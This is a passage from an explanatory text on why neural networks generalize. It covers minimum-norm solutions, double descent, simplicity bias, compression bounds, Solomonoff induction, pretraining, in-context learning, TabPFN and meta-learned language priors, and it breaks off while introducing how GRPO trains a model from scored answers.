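For the new input (2, −1), the first model predicts 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 and the second predicts 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Each model would have made the same prediction before training, because the new input is at right angles to the training input and so no training step changes the prediction for it. The prediction depends entirely on the starting weights, which therefore act as a prior. Under Bayes's rule, the final weights of each model are also the most probable ones if the prior is a normal distribution centred on that model's starting weights, with equal spread in every direction.

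This influence never fades without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. If each step multiplies them by 0.999 before correcting the error, the second model's prediction for (2, −1) falls from 5 to 1.8 after 1,000 steps and to 0.03 after 5,000.

The same reasoning applies to any linear model with more weights than examples. Zhang and colleagues used it to calculate the smallest-norm solution for MNIST directly, without any penalty for complexity, using a method that amounts to a linear model on a very large set of features. The solution fitted every training label and misclassified 1.2% of the test digits.

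But a small norm is not a reliable sign of a good function. When Zhang and colleagues first passed the digits through a filter that picks out strokes, the error halved to 0.6% while the norm rose from about 220 to 390. The norm also depends on the units of the inputs. If we record the second input in the two-weight example in units ten times as large, (1, 2) becomes (1, 0.2) and (2, −1) becomes (2, −0.1). Gradient descent from zero then ends at about (4.81, 0.96) and predicts 9.5 for the new input instead of 0. The data contain the same information, but the solution with the smallest norm is now a different function.

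### What changes in deep networks

In a deep network, each step of gradient descent is still a combination of one gradient per training example. But those gradients change direction as the weights move, so the inputs don't fix in advance which directions training can take. Nobody has proved that training generally ends at the solution nearest the start. The linear account is a good approximation mainly for very wide networks whose weights hardly move. Engineers start the weights at small random numbers rather than zero, because in a network with several layers, weights that all start at zero would have a gradient of zero and never change.

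Adding a layer can change which solution training reaches, even if it doesn't let the model compute anything new. Suppose each input in the example passes through two weights in turn, so that *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each a product of two weights, and all four weights start at 0.001. With small steps, each product grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so the one with the stronger gradient soon becomes much larger than the other. Training ends very close to *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 2.5, and the prediction for (2, −1) is −2.5.

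The single-layer model uses both inputs, while the two-layer model relies almost entirely on one. The two-layer model's solution has the smallest sum of absolute weights, 2.5 compared with 3 for (1, 2). Either solution could reasonably count as the simpler one. In deep networks too, the training procedure and the starting point systematically determine which of the equally well-fitting solutions training reaches, but the rule depends on the architecture.

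### Larger networks can generalize better

In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a pattern they called double descent. As a model gets larger, its error on new data first falls, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. The error peaks around the size at which the model can just fit every training example. Beyond that size it falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

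The smallest-norm solution suggests a reason. If the model in the example has only the first input, *w*₁ must be 5, so the norm is 5. Adding the second input lowers the smallest norm to 2.24, and adding a third input with a value of 2 lowers it to 1.67. When only one solution fits the training data, the model has to use it, even if it swings wildly between the training points. Each extra weight adds more solutions, so the smallest norm among them can shrink but never grow. Whether the solution with the smaller norm is also more accurate depends on the task.

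Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, notes that researchers had described double descent by 1989 and that linear models show it too. He explains double descent by the number of weights, or combinations of weights, that the data firmly determine. This number rises until the model can fit all the training data and then falls, because a larger model spreads the same information over more weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention a 2023 analysis that did not cover deep learning, but in which the second descent disappeared for several other kinds of model once the analysts measured model size differently.

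### Random weights favour simple functions

Networks are biased toward simple functions even before training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied this bias in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), using networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, one for each combination, and the researchers measured its complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten the string.

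They gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, as Guillermo Valle-Pérez, one of the team, had already found with other colleagues in 2019. If all functions had been equally likely, the same one would practically never have come up twice.

Counting how many weights a function leaves free gives a rough explanation. Suppose that 100 bits describe all the weights of a small network. If a function requires particular values for 10 of those bits and the other 90 can be anything, then 2^90 settings produce it. A function that requires particular values for 40 bits has only 2^60 settings, so random weights produce it about a billion times less often. Real networks also have weights that can vary without changing the function. For example, if a unit's weighted sum is negative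 for every input, the unit always outputs zero, and the weights on its outgoing connections make no difference.

A preference for simple functions must be very strong to matter, because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, so there are about 2^80 times as many functions of 100 bits as of 20 bits. If each extra bit also halves a function's probability, the two groups are equally likely overall. If each extra bit divides the probability by only 1.5, a 20-bit function is still about 100 trillion times as likely as a 100-bit one, but the 100-bit functions as a group are about 10 billion times as likely as the 20-bit group.

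Mingard and colleagues used this to test whether the bias helps. They chose networks whose units apply the tanh function, an S-shaped curve, to their weighted sums. When the starting weights of such a network are widely spread, small changes in the input tend to produce unrelated outputs, and the bias towards simple functions weakens. The researchers trained networks with a narrow or a wide spread of starting weights on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors on them, then tested them on the other 64.

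As the counting argument implies, a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. The strongly biased network did much better than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but neither did well when it was very complex. In the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but that was not enough to offset the number of complex ones.

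In another test, the researchers discarded every trained function whose complexity exceeded a limit. With no bias toward simple functions, the error grew steadily as they raised the limit above the complexity of the target, but with a strong bias it hardly changed. A strong enough bias can therefore replace a limit on complexity, at least for functions this small.

### What training and components contribute

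The tendency toward simple functions may not depend on gradient descent. Wilson cites experiments from 2022 in which researchers drew random weights until a network fit the training data. These networks did about as well on new data as those trained in the usual way. Mingard and colleagues cite a similar comparison across many datasets and architectures, in which gradient descent and random sampling found each function with roughly the same probability.

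The two-weight model behaves similarly. If we draw random weights from a normal distribution centred on zero and keep only those that fit the training example, their average is (1, 2), the same point that gradient descent reaches from zero. Random search is too slow for large networks, though, so this evidence comes from settings where it can still succeed. Wilson also accepts that gradient descent can improve generalization, and claims only that respectable results do not depend on it.

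Training adds its own preference for patterns that vary slowly. Neighbouring inputs with the same label push the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up, but the effects largely cancel when labels alternate rapidly between neighbours. If the error on a slow pattern shrinks 100 times as fast as the error on a rapid one, more than 95% of the rapid pattern's error remains when 99% of the slow pattern's error has gone. In 2019, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a sum of sine waves and found that the networks learned the low frequencies first.

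Stopping early can therefore leave a smoother function. Zhang and colleagues found that an Inception network trained on ImageNet without any aids would have scored 63.2% instead of 59.8% if training had stopped at the best moment. They used the test photographs to identify that moment, so the gain is an upper limit. They saw no benefit from stopping early on CIFAR-10.

The bias also depends on the operation each unit applies to its summed input. The usual one, ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, changing the spread of the starting weights barely affected the bias of ReLU networks, unlike that of networks using tanh. Damien Teney and colleagues argued in 2024 that ReLU is the source of the simplicity bias. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney's group later concluded that ReLU networks are nearly ideal for classifying images but less suitable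 for other tasks, such as learning from tables. A strong preference for simple functions can also do harm if the simplest function that fits the data is the wrong one.

### Does simplicity explain generalization?

Wilson thinks that none of these findings calls for a new theory. In his view, a learner should be able to represent almost any function but have a soft bias towards simple ones. He illustrates this with a polynomial that contains powers of *x* up to 150 and has a penalty that increases with the power:

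loss = misfit + the sum over *j* of γ^*j* *w*ⱼ², where γ > 1

If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 on *x* adds 2 to the loss, while a coefficient of 1 on *x*^15 adds 32,768. If the data lie on a straight line, the model fits a straight line. It can also fit pure noise, because the penalty discourages high powers without ruling them out. On three problems of different complexity, Wilson compared a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty to an unpenalised one and a quadratic. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as either of the others at every training set size.

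Wilson relies on an existing bound, from his paper with Goldblum, that gives each function its own prior probability. Unlike a bound based on the size of the function class, it gives different results for real and random labels. Describing a network that has memorised random labels for CIFAR-10 takes at least about 166,000 bits, the length of the labels themselves. With 50,000 examples, the bound then allows an error of 107%, so it guarantees nothing. For a network that fits the real labels perfectly and compresses to 4,000 bits, it allows an error of about 17%. Wilson reports a guarantee close to this for a real network with millions of weights. Using a sharper bound of the same family, Lotfi and colleagues showed in 2022, with at least 95% confidence, that the network would have an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

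Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this account quietly changes what "simple" refers to. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of functions, and theorems connect it to generalization. In newer accounts, it is a property of one trained network, such as a small norm or a short description, and they know of no comparable theorem linking such a property to generalization. They think the word "simplicity" obscures this gap, because it makes a substantial assumption look like Occam's razor, the maxim of preferring simpler explanations.

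They also argue that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it, just as the smallest-norm solution depended on the units of the inputs. Counting adjustable numbers isn't a reliable way to measure simplicity either. The functions sin(α*x*) have only one, α, yet for any *n* there are *n* inputs that these functions can sort into two groups in every possible way.

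On their reading, bounds like Wilson's do apply to single networks but give a strong guarantee only if the networks that fit the data are also compressible. Whether those networks are compressible depends on the data, and Lotfi and colleagues themselves appeal to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that Wilson's bound does not favour simplicity as such. It holds for any code we choose before seeing the data, including one that gives its shortest description to the strange cubic from the 19-value example. But it also doesn't depend on the world being simple. Fewer than 2^4001 functions have descriptions of up to 4,000 bits, and the chance that any of them matches 50,000 random labels is less than 1 in 10^48,000. So if a network that compresses to this size fits all the training labels, luck cannot explain the fit.

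In the classical theory, an engineer who chooses a small class of functions has a guarantee before training, whatever the data. With a soft bias, the guarantee comes only after training, and only if the trained network compresses well. Wilson's theory can therefore certify a particular network, but it does not explain why networks trained on photographs are so often compressible.

Assuming that the world is simple would fill that gap, but Sterkenburg and colleagues consider this assumption too strong and too general. The success of machine learning might count as evidence for it, but they want to explain that success, and it would be circular to explain the success with an assumption that the success is used to support.

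Another possibility is that people make the data simple when they choose what to photograph, which categories to use and which images to discard. These choices may leave easily found patterns that nobody intended. This explanation is less convincing for internet text, which people hardly arranged for machines.

A more modest approach is to explain one domain at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued in 2025 that photographs of the real world share particular statistical regularities, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. Sterkenburg and colleagues endorse none of these answers. Teney's results on images and tables fit this domain-by-domain approach best, since they suggest that the right bias varies with the task.

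### Short programs and available information

Ebtekar and colleagues defend a preference for short programs by asking whether any usable method could do much better. They do not accept past success as a justification.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction now called Solomonoff induction. Imagine a computer that can run any program and receives random coin flips as its program. Let *M*(*x*) be the probability that its output begins with the sequence *x*. To predict the next symbol, the method compares the probabilities *M* gives to the possible continuations of the data so far. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs have more influence, but every program has some.

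Now take any rival predictor whose program is ℓ bits long, and suppose it gives *x* the probability ν(*x*). Because the rival is one of the programs in the mixture,

*M*(*x*) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) ν(*x*)

Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ *M*(*x*) ≤ −log₂ ν(*x*) + ℓ

The left side is Solomonoff induction's total loss over the whole sequence, in bits. It exceeds the rival's loss by at most ℓ, and this excess is called regret. Against a rival with a 10,000-bit program, the regret over a million predictions averages at most 0.01 bits per prediction, for any sequence.

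The length ℓ still depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues deal with this by giving the computer access to a store *q* that holds all the information available to the predictor, including any programming languages it might use. A program is then short if it can easily be put together from the contents of *q*. For example, a computer with internet access can produce the full text of *Hamlet* from a short command that downloads it.

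Their main theorem compares Solomonoff induction with access to *q*, written *M*^*q*, with any rival μₚ that runs the program *p*:

loss of *M*^*q* − loss of μₚ ≤ *I*^*q*(*p* : *x*) + *c*

*I*^*q*(*p* : *x*) is roughly the number of bits by which having *p*, in addition to *q*, shortens the description of the data *x*. The constant *c* depends only on the choice of computer. If *p* contains next year's sports results and those results are the data to be predicted, the bound allows *p* to do much better than *M*^*q*. A huge file of random numbers unrelated to the data would make *p* very long but hardly affect the bound. A rival can therefore do much better than *M*^*q* only if it already contains information about the data that is missing from *q*. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can reliably create such information.

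The theorem does not guarantee accurate predictions. If the data are coin tosses, *M*^*q* predicts badly, and so does every other method. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure it will predict well. Their argument therefore resembles Sterkenburg and Grünwald's justification relative to a class, where the class is all accessible programs. It gives a reason for using short programs but does not explain why photographs have patterns that short programs can capture.

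No computer can calculate *M*^*q*, because no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually produce more output. Any predictor that a computer can run may do worse, by an unlimited margin, than another predictor that confidently predicts the opposite. The theorem also ignores computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that, with unlimited computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer. The constant *c* also matters for short sequences, because the choice of computer can make the first predictions almost anything.

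They say the evidence that real networks resemble this ideal is preliminary. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's weight settings produce functions that a narrow network could also compute. This fits the results with random weights, but a narrow network is not the same as a short program, and it is an open question whether the bias extends to all short programs.

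Other researchers trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs, and the networks then predicted new sequences well. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the training data cannot fully explain this, because by their counting argument those data are consistent with any behaviour on new sequences. The networks must also have had a suitable bias before training, and Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring how close it is to Solomonoff's.

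## Priors learned from earlier data

When they can, engineers usually start a new task with a network already trained on other data rather than with random weights. The earlier training acts as a prior for the new task. Ebtekar and colleagues argue by counting that a learner cannot get its first bias from experience. But a network that starts with some bias, such as a tendency towards simple functions, can get a far more useful one from earlier data. Gradient descent can then adjust the trained weights for the new task, or the network can learn the task from examples in its input without any change to its weights.

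### Starting from trained weights

Pretraining is the first, broad round of training, and fine-tuning is any further training on a narrower task. Suppose a hospital wants a network that finds fractures in X-ray images but has only a few hundred labelled images. Its engineers can take a network trained on millions of ordinary photographs, replace the last layer with random weights because the new task has different answers, and continue gradient descent on the X-rays. The lower layers already respond to edges and textures, so the network mainly has to learn from the labels which of these indicate a fracture.

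In the two-weight model, the starting weights determined every prediction that the training example did not. Pretraining produces better starting weights than random initialization. Engineers usually fine-tune briefly and in small steps, which keeps the network close to those pretrained weights.

We can roughly estimate how much data pretraining saves by using the bound that gives each function its own prior probability. Suppose the right function takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 100 bits to describe as a change to the pretrained network. The pretrained network then needs only about 730 examples to get the guarantee that would take 7,000 from scratch, provided the new examples were not used in pretraining.

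In 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder measured how many labelled examples pretraining can save. They pretrained a language model on Wikipedia and fine-tuned it to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. With 100 labelled reviews, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When they also trained it to predict the words of 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled ones. The method needed fewer labels but not less data, since the model had already trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia, which nobody had to label.

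Pretraining can also change which patterns a network favours. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, imagine telling a learner that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asking for another valid string. One learner might answer "3,4 -> 5" because it goes by the number line, and another "3,4 -> 3" because it prefers strings that share characters with the example. Both answers fit the example, so the choice depends on the learner's biases. Griffiths and colleagues argue that a pretrained network can have entirely different biases from one trained from scratch, so experiments on networks without pretraining are weak evidence of what pretrained ones will learn easily.

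### Inferring the task from the input

A language model can also pick up a task from its prompt. If the prompt gives a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, the model will usually continue with the French for that word, without further training. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's researchers first demonstrated it on a large scale with GPT-3 in 2020.

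Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2022 that treats it as Bayesian inference about the task. The network considers the tasks that could have produced the examples *D* in the prompt, and averages their predictions for the new input *x*:

P(*y* | *x*, *D*) = the sum over tasks *t* of P(*y* | *x*, *t*) × P(*t* | *D*)

By Bayes's rule, a task's weight, P(*t* | *D*), is higher if the task was common in training and if it explains the examples well.

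Suppose a prompt contains pairs of digits, each followed by an answer, and only two tasks are possible. One is to give the larger digit of the pair, and the other is to give the second digit. In the training data, 20% of such sequences came from the "larger" task and 80% from the "second" task. Both contain mistakes. The right digit appears 90% of the time, and each of the other nine digits appears 1.1% of the time. The prompt gives three examples and a new pair:

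3, 8 → 8

2, 5 → 5

9, 4 → 9

7, 1 → ?

The examples 3, 8 → 8 and 2, 5 → 5 fit both tasks equally well, so after reading them the network should still give the "larger" task a probability of 0.20. For the input 7, 1, averaging over the two tasks would then give the answer 7 a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.011, or 0.19, and the answer 1 a probability of 0.72. The example 9, 4 → 9 is 81 times as probable under the "larger" task, so it raises the odds of that task from 1:4 to 81:4, a probability of 0.95. The average now gives the answer 7 a probability of 0.86 and the answer 1 a probability of 0.05.

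One informative example was enough here because the prior favoured the wrong task by only four to one. If only one in a million training sequences had come from the "larger" task, it would have taken four such examples to make that task the more probable one. If none had, no number of examples would have been enough.

This happens without anyone programming Bayes's rule into the network. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the actual frequencies, as with the scrawl that 70 people out of 100 read as a 9. Among all training sequences that begin with these three examples, 95% come from the "larger" task, so a network that minimizes the loss must give the averaged prediction.

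This argument describes the best possible predictor, and a real network may fall short of it. The type of data also seems to matter. Stephanie Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that in-context learning appeared only when the training data were bursty, meaning the same items recurred close together, as rare words do in a text. The Bayesian account is hard to test on a model trained on the internet, because nobody can list the tasks in its training data or say how common each one is. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the tasks themselves.

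### Networks fitted to synthetic tables

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, did this for tables, where the task is to predict one column from the others, such as a patient's diagnosis from test results. For 20 years, the strongest methods for this were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees of yes-or-no questions. Pretraining on real tables is difficult because the same number can be a dose in one table and a temperature in another, while a word keeps much of its meaning from text to text.

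The network TabPFN trains entirely on artificial tables. For each table, a program chooses a size and randomly generates a structural causal model, which is a diagram of cause and effect between hidden quantities. To make a row, it feeds random noise into the quantities that have no causes and calculates the others from them. The calculations use small neural networks, decision trees or sorting into categories, with a little noise added at each step. The program then randomly picks some quantities as the visible columns and another as the target. Finally, it distorts some columns and leaves some cells empty, because real tables have these problems.

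The program made about 100 million tables. A transformer received each table with some target values hidden and learned to predict those values from the other rows. Training took two weeks on eight graphics cards. When given the labelled and unlabelled rows of a real table together, the network predicts the missing labels in a single pass, with its weights unchanged. The output approximates the average over tasks given above, with the table-making program as the prior. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) writes the average as an integral because the possible ways of generating a table form a continuous range.

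Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 on classification, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest tree method. After tuning, the averages were 0.952 and 0.822. The rescaling can make small differences in accuracy look large, and CatBoost still won on some datasets. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest other methods that had been tuned for four hours. That time excludes TabPFN's two weeks of pretraining, which only has to happen once.

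Engineers here have a prior in the strict sense, which they wrote as a program rather than a formula. They did not write the method for solving the tasks. TabPFN, for example, learned to deal with missing values without anyone specifying how, because the artificial tables it trained on had gaps.

The program that generates the training tables also limits what such a network does well. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) warns that a network trained on generic artificial tables may give biased results on records of people choosing between options, because those records have a structure that the tables lack. Developers often address such weaknesses by changing the program. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes one version in which the causal relations drift over time, as they do in many real records, and another that mixes in tables made by collections of decision trees.

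Prior Labs' report on its latest version, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), gives a limit of a million rows and 6,000 columns and ranks it first on seven public benchmarks. The company had adjusted the artificial tables towards kinds of data that earlier versions handled badly. On one of the harder benchmarks, carefully tuned conventional neural networks still scored higher on very large tables, on predicting later records from earlier ones, and on predicting for groups missing from the labelled rows, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs reports that on tables of up to 100,000 rows, its network matched the best of the others on the last two kinds of task.

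Other researchers' results on medical records are more mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports scores for the previous version, TabPFN-3. On MIMIC and eICU, two large collections of intensive-care records, it scored 0.792 and 0.759, while the tree method XGBoost scored 0.819 and 0.792. On small tables about diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer, TabPFN-3 was slightly ahead, but by less than the margins of error. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) reports a similar finding. These results are roughly what one would expect, because a prior matters most when a task has few examples and less when it has enough to train a good model from scratch.

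### Distilling a prior over languages

Language is a harder test for a chosen prior because nobody can write a program that generates realistic human languages. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) used formal languages instead. A formal language is a set of strings that fit an exact definition, such as "an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B", which allows ACF and ACCB but not AFC. Their program builds definitions from a few operations, including joining, choosing, repeating and synchronising two parts of a string. The prior gives higher probability to definitions that need fewer operations, and so to simpler languages.

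They transferred the prior to a network by meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly. At each step, the program draws a new language and copies the network. The copy trains on some strings from that language and takes a test on others. Gradient descent then adjusts the original network's weights so that a copy trained in the same way would do better on the test:

new starting weights = old starting weights − γ × gradient of the trained copy's test loss

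Here γ is the step size, and the gradient is with respect to the starting weights.

Suppose a model has one weight, whose ideal value is 4 for half of the tasks and 6 for the rest, and one training step halves the distance to the ideal. Meta-learning finds a starting weight of 5, from which one step reaches 4.5 or 5.5, compared with 2 or 3 from a starting weight of 0. Ordinary pretraining on all the tasks mixed together would also find 5 here. In a real network the two methods can give different results, and when McCoy and Griffiths tried ordinary pretraining on the same languages, it worked substantially worse than meta-learning.

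After meta-learning on 25,000 languages, the network was trained on each of 56 formal languages it had not seen, using between 1 and 10,000 strings. A network with the same architecture and training procedure, but random starting weights, needed about ten times as many strings to reach a given score. The meta-trained network scored nearly as well as a Bayesian program by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi that searches through definitions directly. The network took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian program took between a minute and a week.

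They then trained both networks on 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing among at each point. The meta-trained network reached 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75. Across 40 runs of each, the difference is too consistent to be chance, but it is only half a percent. The gain was larger for some combinations of network size and smaller amounts of text.

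McCoy and Griffiths also gave the networks pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which one got the higher probability. The meta-trained network did better on all four sets of pairs, by about 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. Much of the gain on two of the sets came from sentences with repeated structures, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". This fits the prior, which included an operation for repetition. The meta-trained network was also more likely to predict a sentence it had just read. McCoy and Griffiths had attributed this to the operation that keeps two parts in step, but networks whose prior lacked that operation showed the same tendency. They concluded that the method reliably transfers a chosen bias to tasks like those in the meta-training, but that its effects on other tasks are harder to predict.

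### Do favourable starting weights count as a prior?

Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, object that this method does not install a prior in the strict sense. Taking logarithms in Bayes's rule shows what they mean. The most probable hypothesis *h* after data *D* is the one that minimises

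−ln P(*D* | *h*) − ln P(*h*)

The term −ln P(*D* | *h*) measures how badly the hypothesis fits the data, and −ln P(*h*) penalises hypotheses that are improbable under the prior. When McCoy and Griffiths train their network on a new language, they minimise only the first term. Their meta-learning produces a single set of starting weights, and nothing in the loss keeps the network's weights close to it.

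Well and colleagues argue that this matters in practice. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 passes through the data for 10 strings and 15 passes for 100 strings. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the training loss kept falling, but the loss on new strings gradually rose. The rise was clearest in languages where few of the test strings had appeared in training. A penalty in the loss would have kept working however long training lasted.

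They also criticise the score, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. They tested the language whose strings are some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. Trained on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network got a perfect score. It correctly predicted where a string should end for up to 38 As but failed for every larger number they tried, up to 1,000. With 100,000 training strings, it still failed beyond 45. The Bayesian program had found the definition, so it would be right for any number. The network's architecture can count, so it can represent the right solution, but training did not find it.

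One possible defence is that favourable starting weights and short training together act as a prior, because training can then only reach weights near the start. Researchers proved something like this in 2018 for linear models with normally distributed weights, which resemble the two-weight model. Well and colleagues reply that the proof does not cover these networks, that the resulting prior may not match the intended one, and that a fixed number of training passes is unlikely to suit every language.

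Their objection is sound for the strict sense of a prior, and it undermines the claim that the network generalizes like the Bayesian program. It affects the comparison with an ordinary network less. Both networks trained on each formal language for the same time and by the same procedure, so stopping early cannot by itself explain why one needed only a tenth as many strings as the other. In the loose sense, the favourable weights are a prior, though long training can override it. The tenfold saving was measured with the score that Well and colleagues criticise, so it holds for common strings but not necessarily for long ones.

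Another critique, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, disputes that the experiments show rapid learning of English. The English results give it some support, since the prior was meant to make language easier to learn but improved perplexity by only half a percent.

### Predicting text after training on none

When a network learns in context, nobody has to decide when to stop training it on the new task, because its weights do not change. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) applied the method behind TabPFN to sequences. Their Prior-Fitted Language Model has about 300 million weights and trained on 150 billion bytes of artificial data that contained no text in any language.

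A new random machine generates each training sequence. It has between 8 and 32 nodes, each holding a number between −1 and 1. At each time step, a node takes the values of a few other nodes, applies a randomly chosen function to them, such as a polynomial, a decision tree or a small neural network, and adds a little noise. Eight of the nodes are visible. The machine turns each of their values into a 0 or a 1, depending on which half of the range it falls in, and these eight digits form one byte, the unit in which computers store text. Any other nodes act as hidden memory. Some nodes change only every 2, 4, 8 or more steps, so earlier parts of a sequence can affect much later ones. Making every node change at every step reduced this long-range dependence by 18%.

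Because no machine occurs twice, the network can lower its loss only by inferring from the start of a sequence how the rest will behave, not by memorising sequences. The noise gives every possible sequence some probability, so the prior does not rule out English or Chinese, though no machine was built to produce them.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then gave the network Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. A predictor that treats every byte value as equally likely needs 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes, the network needed between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. Two bits correspond to a choice among four equally likely bytes. These figures are hard to compare across languages because an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three, so 0.9 bits per byte can mean 2.7 bits per character.

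They also compared the network with three compression methods that likewise start without knowledge of the data and adapt as they read it. One uses pairs of neighbouring bytes, gzip uses repeated passages, and PPMd predicts each byte from several preceding ones. The table gives bits per byte, so lower is better.

| Data | Best of the three compression methods | Prior-Fitted Language Model |
|---|---|---|
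| Source code | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| Molecules written as text | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Proteins | 4.13 | 3.89 |
| Bacterial DNA | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Piano music | 2.99 | 2.63 |
| Speech recordings | 4.90 | 4.18 |

The network was better on all six kinds of data, which is good evidence that one prior can help in many domains. The improvement on DNA is slight, since guessing among its four letters takes only 2 bits. But the comparison does not include Wikipedia, and PPMd would also improve as it read a million bytes of English, so it is unclear from these results how much of the fall from 8 bits is due to the artificial training.

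The model's weights were not trained on real text, but the researchers used text to design the prior. They chose the settings of the random machines used for training according to how well the resulting network predicted natural language. This passes on far less information than training on text would, but the prior still depends on language. They also measured only how well the network predicted bytes, which improves a great deal once a network has learned common words and spellings, so the results don't show whether it learned grammar or meaning. The researchers say its predictions are still worse than those of modern models trained on trillions of words.

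Tests on mathematical sequences give a better idea of what the network infers. In one test, it read a sequence with a 1 for every prime number and a 0 for every other number. After a million digits, it needed 0.28 bits per digit, while a predictor that uses only the frequency of primes among numbers of that size needs 0.37. A predictor that also rules out large even numbers would need 0.30, and one that rules out multiples of three as well would need 0.25. The network has found some regularity in the primes, but no more than simple patterns of this kind would explain. On the binary digits of π, which follow an exact rule but look random, it never did better than chance.

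The network's results on numerals are similar. After 8,192 examples, it correctly picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. A program that compared the digits in order would always be right. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich point out that people comparing digits also find close numbers harder, and that small children can judge approximate sums before they can calculate exact ones. A similar pattern of errors does not show that the network and the children use a similar method.

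### How much language a child needs

Children learn to speak from far less language than large language models are trained on. Griffiths and colleagues put a person's experience at 10 to 100 million words and the pretraining of large models at trillions. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich compare tens of millions of words with tens of trillions, a factor of about a million. The factor is 10,000 if the child hears 100 million words and the model is trained on one trillion. Griffiths and colleagues report that models trained on as little text as a child hears have much weaker language abilities, and they take the need for so much data as evidence that language models lack human-like inductive biases.

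Part of the gap has other causes. A child hears words while looking at the things they refer to, and people respond when the child speaks. A word count leaves out both. A language model also learns much that no child knows, including dozens of languages, programming and the contents of encyclopedias, and a large share of its trillions of words goes towards this. Basic grammar seems to need far fewer. In McCoy and Griffiths' experiment, the ordinary network had no prior designed for language and read only 8.6 million words. Yet in one set of sentence pairs that did not involve repeated structures, it preferred the grammatical sentence 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The meta-trained network did no better on those pairs. Both networks fell well short of a fluent speaker, so a gap remains even for grammar.

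The remaining gap is a reason to think that children have a better prior for language than a newly initialised network, but that prior need not be specific to language. Griffiths and colleagues mention evidence that babies tend to keep track of objects and look for causes, and these biases could help them learn what words mean. The gap also doesn't show how much of the prior is innate, since children spend a year or so watching and listening before they start to talk. McCoy and Griffiths say that they use meta-learning as a tool and do not claim that people get their biases this way.

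Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich suggest that evolution gave children a prior over possible languages, and they built their model to imitate this. The model's results make it plausible that such a prior could help without containing any words or grammar. Its longest test used a million bytes, equivalent to about 200,000 English words, which is well below what a child hears. But the model had already trained on 150 billion bytes of artificial sequences, so whether it learns from little data depends on whether those count. The same difficulty applies to children, because nobody knows how to express evolution's contribution as a number of words.

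## Why trial-and-error learning depends on the starting model

Labelled examples and ordinary text give a network the right output. In reinforcement learning, the network gets only a score for an output it has already produced. Its starting weights determine which outputs it is likely to produce, so they also determine what it can learn from the scores.

### How scored attempts change a network

Suppose engineers ask a pretrained language model to compute 17 × 24. The model writes 16 answers, which differ because it draws each token at random according to its own probabilities. A program scores each answer 1 if it ends in 408 and 0 otherwise. GRPO, the method described earlier, turns each score into a value *A* by subtracting the mean of the group's scores and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

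Gradient descent then uses the model's own answers as training text, with this loss for each one:

loss = −*A* × ln P(answer)

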